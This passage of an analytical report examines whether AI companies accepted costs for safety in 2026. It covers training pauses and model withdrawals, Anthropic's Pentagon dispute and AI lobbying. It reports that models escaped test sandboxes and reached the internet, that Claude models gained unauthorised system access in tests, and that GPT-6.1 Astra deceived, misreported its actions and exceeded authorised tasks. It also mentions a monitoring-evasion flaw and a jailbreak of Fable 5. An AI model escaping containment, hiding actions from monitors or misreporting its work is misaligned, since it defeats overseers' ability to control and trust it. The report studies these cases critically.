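A Harvard economist writing in Business Standard uses the breach to illustrate the danger of treating safety as an afterthought, which is a little unfair because OpenAI was running the test to find out how dangerous its models were. But OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack. So it was protecting the models it sold better than those it was testing, as one would expect if customer demand funds most of the protection.

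OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring didn't cover every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The company may or may not have limited the earlier monitoring to save computing power.

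### The pauses of August

OpenAI first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI said the new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

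On 7 August OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks without human help, and that it would slow the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI was responding to a test result while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news, though Astra had played no part in that attack.

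The delay was short. Selected organisations got GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The 3 September release came 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so nobody outside the company can say how many sales it lost.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not at first pause its own training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Yet Anthropic had already checked its records, prompted by an earlier OpenAI disclosure, and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests. Its researchers had initially taken the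 Hugging Face attack as proof that their own approach was safer.

On 31 August Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some work. It had stopped outside organisations' cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some environments were still awaiting human review. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical review of the announcement, describes the training pause as smaller than OpenAI's.

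Pausing outside tests doesn't directly affect revenue, so it is a different kind of sacrifice from pausing training. It removes the danger that a test will go wrong, but outsiders learn less about what the next model can do during the pause. Anthropic has since let the tests resume under stricter rules. They matter because Anthropic admitted in September that its own checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

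Meta had also reported that a model had escaped from a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down, so the delay supported his argument that companies can be trusted to decide for themselves. His statement is weak evidence without a planned release date or a cost for the delay.

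### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around a restriction on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm after the most serious kind of alert. The company has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

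OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and using them internally with tools. It told the public five days after the incident. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape to the live internet. Training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

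The cost is again unknown, but this pause is better evidence than the August one. The incident seems to have done little harm, and OpenAI acted before anyone outside knew about it. But the Hugging Face attack had already shown how another escape could hurt the company. OpenAI also resumed training three weeks before announcing it on 23 October, so during that time it had the reputation of a company that had paused, without the expense.

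### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its best model that it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent at difficult tasks, which customers want, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

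OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's shares began trading two days later.

The replacement arrived 17 to 47 days later than the planned model would have, depending on which date in October OpenAI had planned. OpenAI took in about $109 million a day in the third quarter. If it lost a tenth of its sales during the delay, which is only a guess, the loss was between $0.2 billion and $0.5 billion, or at most 5% of its third-quarter operating loss. The true loss may have been smaller, because customers already had new models to use. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September,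 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a week before the withdrawal.

The loss may also have been larger, because seven weeks without the planned upgrade could be one reason OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn.

This is the strongest case in the record. OpenAI was making heavy losses and trailing Anthropic in revenue, yet it gave up the release before the model had reached any customers. The case still falls short on the third condition, because a company that cared only about profit might also have waited. Customers suffer when an agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI also made the announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when another scandal would have been especially awkward.

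OpenAI also did not withdraw the older model, GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have detected that the targets weren't real. But based on its own tests, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. Withdrawing it would cost OpenAI far more than cancelling the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers already use it.

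### The cases side by side

| Decision | Trigger | Known cost | How long it lasted | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Competition, weak regulation and unclear test results | None, as it avoided a possible future cost | The pledge had lasted 29 months | OpenAI and Google had adopted similar frameworks after the first version |
| Anthropic's security drive and limits on Mythos (April) | Its own view that Mythos was dangerous and a target for thieves | Work of about 150 engineers, and most new features | One month for training environments, until early summer for most teams | OpenAI offered its cyber models to more users |
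| OpenAI pauses training (announced in August) | Hugging Face attack and early tests of Astra | "Great cost", no figure | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Anthropic said it needn't slow down |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra (August) | Tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks | No figure | At most 27 days from the announcement | Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August |
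| Anthropic pauses risky training and outside tests (August) | Three break-ins by its models during tests | No figure | Several weeks, longer for some environments | OpenAI had already announced a pause |
| Meta delays Muse (disclosed in September) | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Unknown | Leaders of four rivals called for slower development |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | A model in training reached the internet | No figure | 11 days | Anthropic later reported delaying one stage of training |
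| OpenAI withdraws GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | No figure, perhaps $0.2bn to $0.5bn | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic went ahead with its listing |

According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Altman also said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share listing. A company with losses like OpenAI's gives up a lot by postponing a chance to raise money. But sceptics told Hindustan Times that both OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to wait, and that explanation is more plausible for OpenAI because its sales were weak in the autumn. OpenAI is also raising money privately.

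### What staff said

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he feared that his employer and its competitors were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist who stayed, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

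Coxon's warning is the strongest sign of sincerity among the three statements, because he gave up a job. But all three are mainly about how dangerous AI is, and none describes a manager who overruled a safety team for revenue.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, blames commercial motives more directly, accusing the companies of moving recklessly in pursuit of market share. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that current employees sometimes invite him to speak and keep asking one another whether they should stop. Kokotajlo now campaigns on the issue, and the employees who invite him are probably more worried than most.

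Hindustan Times also describes how competition affects what companies research. OpenAI set an internal model to work on a famous mathematical problem after its staff saw online rumours that Anthropic had solved one. When the model seemed to succeed, people at the company saw it as a victory in the commercial race. This happened the same week Coxon resigned.

By November, the concern had spread to models that nobody outside the companies had used. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of the companies' discussions. Employees of both companies said that the next models were more capable but harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. The companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house or to stop training more advanced ones. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist,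 Jakub Pachocki, publicly argued for limiting the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them.

OpenAI replied that its safety requirements can delay releases. It had already cited its training pauses and the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra as examples. Anthropic said it had delayed one stage of training to strengthen security. Neither company announced a general halt, and OpenAI began offering another new model in ChatGPT on 23 November.

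A company could still profit from a model it kept in-house, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house would not remove the danger.

### Did they give up revenue, or only react to exposure?

On the more favourable reading, developers accept losses for safety. Anthropic restricted Mythos and halted work on new features without a scandal forcing it to, and OpenAI withheld a flagship model while the company was losing money. The chief executives called for slower development even though their companies had share listings ahead. Martin notes that AI stocks fell afterwards, so shareholders evidently expected restraint to be expensive.

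The less favourable reading is that companies slow down only after problems are exposed. OpenAI widened its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched its records for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed that attack. In February, when there was no public pressure, Anthropic loosened its pledge. Most of the pauses lasted a few weeks, and the companies then went back to training and selling. Critics quoted by Mills expect the money at stake to outweigh safety every time.

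The February revision is evidence against the strictest version of the first reading, and the April measures, if Anthropic's account of them is accurate, are evidence against the strictest version of the second. The pattern that best fits all the cases is that developers accept delays of a few weeks, or perhaps the loss of a few percent of revenue, when they have found a specific fault that they know how to fix. They haven't accepted open-ended delays or losses to address a general danger, and Anthropic says openly in its revised policy that it won't do so alone unless it is well ahead.

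Companies can also limit the cost of caution by selling the dangerous ability to fewer people. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates at the highest level of cyber risk, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It planned to extend access within weeks to every approved customer in the same programme.

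### What the cases can't decide

Outsiders can't infer a company's motive for a pause from its timing alone. An incident like the Hugging Face attack both embarrasses a company and shows that its models are more dangerous than it thought, so a developer would have slowed down afterward whether it cared only about the public or only about its share price. To distinguish these motives, an outsider would need a case in which a company found a serious danger it could have kept secret and would have lost a lot of money by acting on it. The September pause comes closest, but OpenAI has not published what it cost.

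Nobody outside the companies knows when they would have released their models if safety had not been a concern. A company can present an ordinary engineering delay as caution, or it can hold a model back for safety without saying so, to avoid alarming investors.

The public record also probably omits the least flattering cases, because companies announce their pauses but have no reason to mention refusing a researcher's request for a delay. Outside assessors could find such refusals if developers let them see how release decisions are made, but so far they have mostly reported technical faults. For example, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review at OpenAI, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed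 every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

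## Military and security agencies as customers

Armed forces and intelligence agencies influence AI developers less through what they spend than through powers that other customers don't have. In February 2026 Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, the refusal that put the most revenue at risk that year. The government responded with measures that Anthropic said could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, far more than the Pentagon had agreed to pay the company.

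### What a military customer brings

Direct revenue from these agencies is small. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Even the full amount would have brought Anthropic only $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of its annualized sales in early 2026. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the same ceiling in the summer of 2025.

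Developers are probably attracted more by the hope of later contracts. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. A developer that one day received 1% of that would receive $10 billion a year, about 15% of Anthropic's annual sales at the third-quarter rate.

Military customers also offer access to secret work. Security officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, so a rival can't quickly replace a cleared supplier. The supplier may learn from the agencies how foreign spies operate, which would help it protect its own models.

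A developer that the government needs also gains some political protection. In April 2026, weeks after President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, White House officials were talking with Dario Amodei about working together on Claude Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model. Such protection could make AI more dangerous if officials became reluctant to enforce safety rules against a company they relied on.

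Unlike an ordinary customer, which can only buy elsewhere if it dislikes a developer's terms, the US government can also punish the developer by restricting its exports, investigating it and pressing other companies to drop it.

### How the companies' rules changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on defences against drones.

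In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its Maven contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead AI development at a time of global competition.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under looser rules than Anthropic sets for the public. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

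As the table shows, the 2025 agreements would have been a small part of each company's revenue even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year. The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are their third-quarter 2026 sales multiplied by four, and the figure for Google's parent, Alphabet, is for 2025.

| Company | Change in its rules | Annual revenue | $200 million as a share of revenue |
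|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped its ban on military uses | $40bn | 0.5% |
| Anthropic | Loosened its rules for defence customers but kept two bans | $68bn | 0.3% |
| Google | Dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance | More than $400bn | Less than 0.05% |

Sums this small can't explain the changes by themselves. OpenAI and Google may have wanted larger contracts later or better relations with the US government, or they may have believed that democracies need the technology. Any of these motives would have led to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell which one was decisive.

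### The two restrictions

Most of what is publicly known about Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which reviewed the emails. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

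Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so serious. To illustrate with invented numbers, a model that chose 10,000 targets during a war and misidentified one in 1,000 would order ten wrong strikes. If a person checked every target and caught four in five errors, two wrong strikes would remain.

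Anthropic's objection to surveillance was that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with personal records, so a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow too much. American agencies can already buy some of these records, such as phone locations, from commercial data brokers. They don't have enough staff to piece together the lives of a whole population from them, but an AI system might do it cheaply.

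Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, Anthropic's bans on these two uses would have barely restricted the military, and the company would have gained little by insisting on them.

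The disagreement was about who would decide the difficult cases. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. An officer with seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. But Anthropic could not have interfered in practice, because the bans were only terms in a contract and the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

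### The deadline and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

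Two days later, Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

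The designation comes from laws meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage or infiltration. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government had never before publicly applied it to an American company.

Anthropic heard from more than 100 worried business customers. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars overall in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would have been 20 times the Pentagon contract's maximum annual revenue.

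### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. OpenAI described the limit on autonomous weapons as applying where the law or Pentagon policy already required human control. xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems a few days earlier.

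OpenAI's limits would depend on rules that the government can change. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. Anthropic's ban would have stayed in the contract even if the policy changed.

In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He had a commercial reason to disparage a rival. Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, a working technical safeguard could make OpenAI's models refuse a forbidden request even if nobody at OpenAI knew about it.

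### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

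The Pentagon's case also weakened during the lawsuit. It had warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but her final order permanently blocks the wider punishment, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

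The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

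*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority did not require evidence of malice. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply a changed version. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

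The evidence supports a decision to stop buying Claude much better than it supports treating Anthropic as a saboteur. The majority's fear has some basis, because a developer decides during training what its model will refuse, and the Pentagon's tests before deployment could miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. But every developer has this power, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. A company planning to sabotage the military in secret would also be unlikely to start by publishing its objections.

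For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defence work, but Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

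On 18 November, the government opposed the request for a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

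### The summer export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic, issuing an export control order. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and led the company to switch both off.

Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The government acted after a trusted partner reported a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards that gave users Mythos-level abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Amazon's report is more credible because Amazon owns Anthropic shares and sells it computing power, which gave it financial reasons to keep quiet.

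The Commerce Department eased the order on 26 June by letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards for future releases and to report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

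There is only weak evidence that the order was further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, even though OpenAI had accepted the military's terms. But that was a request, whereas the order to Anthropic shut down two products. Sam Altman said he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

The episode lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. It showed that the government could halt a developer's sales of a model within a day. A developer can't prepare for such an order by spending more on safety unless officials explain what would satisfy them. Export rules for AI chips sold to China work differently and are part of a wider policy dispute.

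### Do commercial suppliers hurry armed forces?

Critics accuse technology companies of pushing armies to adopt AI before it has been properly tested. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, develops this criticism in *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling* (2025). She argues that venture capitalists bring their priorities of speed and rapid growth into defence, where these compete with military norms of caution and restraint.

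Venture funding can push start-ups that sell weapons to seek large government contracts quickly. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 start-ups and wants to turn its $200 million into $600 million within ten years. If 15 of them fail and four only return the original investment, the last has to return $560 million, or 56 times what the fund put in. A start-up that grows steadily is of little use to such a fund. A weapons start-up would probably need a very large government contract to produce that return, and two extra years of field trials could use up a fifth of the fund's life.

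Investors and suppliers also have unusual access to the Pentagon. On 30 September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to advise on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, whose companies both sell to the Pentagon. Three watchdog groups have sued over the project's secrecy and possible conflicts of interest, and a judge called its work "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the project, says taking part gives companies no advantage in winning contracts.

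The Pentagon is also considering a loan of up to $15 billion to Hadrian Automation, which plans automated arms factories, according to a ProPublica investigation summarised in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The loan would be almost twice Hadrian's value. A venture firm connected to Donald Trump Jr. has invested in the company, which is a good reason to scrutinise the loan but doesn't show that the factories are a bad idea.

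There is better evidence that opening military procurement to new companies can help. *Opening Up Military Innovation*, by Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong, compared companies that narrowly won small research awards from the US Air Force with companies that narrowly missed them. Winning made a company more likely to attract venture capital and win later military contracts when the Air Force let applicants propose their own ideas, but not when it specified the topic in detail. Outsiders evidently offered some things that the military wanted but had not thought to request. However, a later contract doesn't prove that a product is safe, and most of these products were not autonomous weapons.

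Armies may also have good reasons of their own to hurry. A country under attack from drones loses people every month it waits for a better defence, and its enemy may not wait for careful tests.

In the Anthropic dispute, the customer wanted fewer limits and the supplier said the technology wasn't ready. In his January memorandum, Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The dispute is strong evidence that haste doesn't always start with the seller. But competition among sellers helped the Pentagon move faster. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Anthropic's warning would have been harder to dismiss if they had.

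The criticism is therefore most convincing for companies that need a military contract to survive. A developer with plenty of other business gains less from rushing a weapon into service and may lose civilian customers if the weapon fails.

### Can a supplier with other customers say no?

Anthropic seems to illustrate the value of having customers besides the Pentagon. It was risking a contract worth about 0.5% of its sales. A contractor that earned $900 million of its $1 billion in annual revenue from the Pentagon would have to close most of its business if it refused the department's terms.

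But a government can also put pressure on a company's other customers. Many of Anthropic's customers also work for the military, and Hegseth's order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Some of its suppliers would have faced the same choice. Amazon and Google provide much of Anthropic's computing power and also hold military contracts, so the order, read literally, might have left Anthropic unable to run Claude. Anthropic's broad customer base limited the financial loss from refusing when only one contract was affected, but it also gave the government more ways to retaliate.

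Lin's court order suspended the measures after four weeks, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly. Without the order, the cost to Anthropic could have been much higher. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still tells investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

Other companies have probably learned from this that they can survive a refusal but should expect it to hurt their business. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller developer, without Anthropic's money for lawyers or its popularity with businesses, might give in before a court could help.

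A company's refusal also does little good if another company takes the job. After Google left Project Maven, Palantir developed the Maven Smart System, which the US military and NATO now use to analyse battlefields and identify targets.

Anthropic's refusal may have achieved slightly more. It made a secret negotiation public, and OpenAI felt the need to explain its own limits on surveillance and weapons. If Claude was better than the available alternatives, losing it might also have delayed some military uses. The loss could do harm as well as good, because a less capable model may make more mistakes in lawful, uncontroversial work.

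### Who should set the limits

Officials in the Trump administration argue that decisions about military uses of AI belong to the government. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

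This argument has merit despite the insults that accompanied it. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A company doesn't see the secret intelligence that might justify an operation. An army that bought from five developers could end up with five different sets of rules. And if a company has no authority to expose the public to catastrophic risk for profit, good intentions don't give it authority over national defence.

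However, a company can refuse to sell a product for a particular use without controlling the military. Anthropic's bans covered only Claude, and the Pentagon could use other models or build its own. Suppliers often limit how customers use their products, and an engineer can warn that a bridge won't carry a tank without taking command of the army. Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, so the military had good reason to take the company's warning about autonomous weapons seriously.

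That reason applies less well to surveillance. Anthropic would presumably object even if Claude could monitor Americans accurately, because it was also concerned about civil liberties. An elected legislature has a much better claim than a company to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. But "all lawful uses" left the decision to the executive, which wanted to use Claude and would interpret the law in secret. Congress hadn't decided how the law should treat AI that can assemble millions of legally purchased records.

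The principle that elected governments should decide supports a clear law more than the Pentagon's contract. Until such a law exists, a company's refusal is a weak protection, because a new chief executive could abandon it or a rival could accept the work. The refusal is still legitimate if the company states its limits openly and lets the customer leave.

The principle is also harder to apply outside the United States. On 27 November Poland signed a five-year deal for the Maven Smart System, worth about $300 million. Its defence minister promised that Poland would hold "all the keys", because the servers and data would stay with its armed forces. Banner and Backbone points out that this doesn't settle who updates the software, or what Poland could do if it wanted to leave the deal after three years. Polish voters can replace their own government but have no vote over an American supplier's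 rules or an American export order like the one in June.

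## How companies influence security policy

When elected governments decide how people may use dangerous AI, they have to listen to AI companies, which know far more about their products than any regulator does. But these companies stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from those decisions.

### Capture, expertise and shared interests

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape the rules to serve their own interests at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Even without bribes, an agency with few engineers may adopt the industry's view because it never hears another.

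An agency can also follow a company's advice for good reasons. For example, a regulator might drop a proposed safety test because a developer says it would take six months. If the developer is right, the regulator has learned something useful from an expert. But if the test would take two weeks and nobody at the agency could check, the developer has captured the decision.

A company's interest sometimes coincides with the public's. A maker of smoke alarms profits from a law that requires them, and the law still saves lives. So it is better to ask whether an official who had the same facts but didn't depend on the company would have chosen the rule than to ask only who benefits from it.

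### Lobbying

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Between July and September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each sum was a company record. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight puts their combined spending higher, at $7.5 million. The companies used different accounting methods, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

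AI companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024 and $6 million in 2025. The AI developers still spend less than Google, which regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

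These amounts are tiny for such companies. Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying spending equaled about 16 minutes of its revenue. Spending is therefore a poor measure of influence, since these companies could easily spend ten times as much if they needed to.

Some of what the companies ask for could make AI safer. OpenAI lobbied for protection from competition law when rivals share information. This protection would help companies warn one another about dangerous faults, but it could also make it easier for them to coordinate against customers. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the lobbying has been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

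### The 2026 elections

The companies and their leaders spent much more on elections. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026. A super PAC is a political action committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

| Network | Prominent donors | What it wants | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
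|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Light federal rules instead of state laws | At least $54m | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic | Stricter oversight of AI | More than $63m | 10 of 17 |

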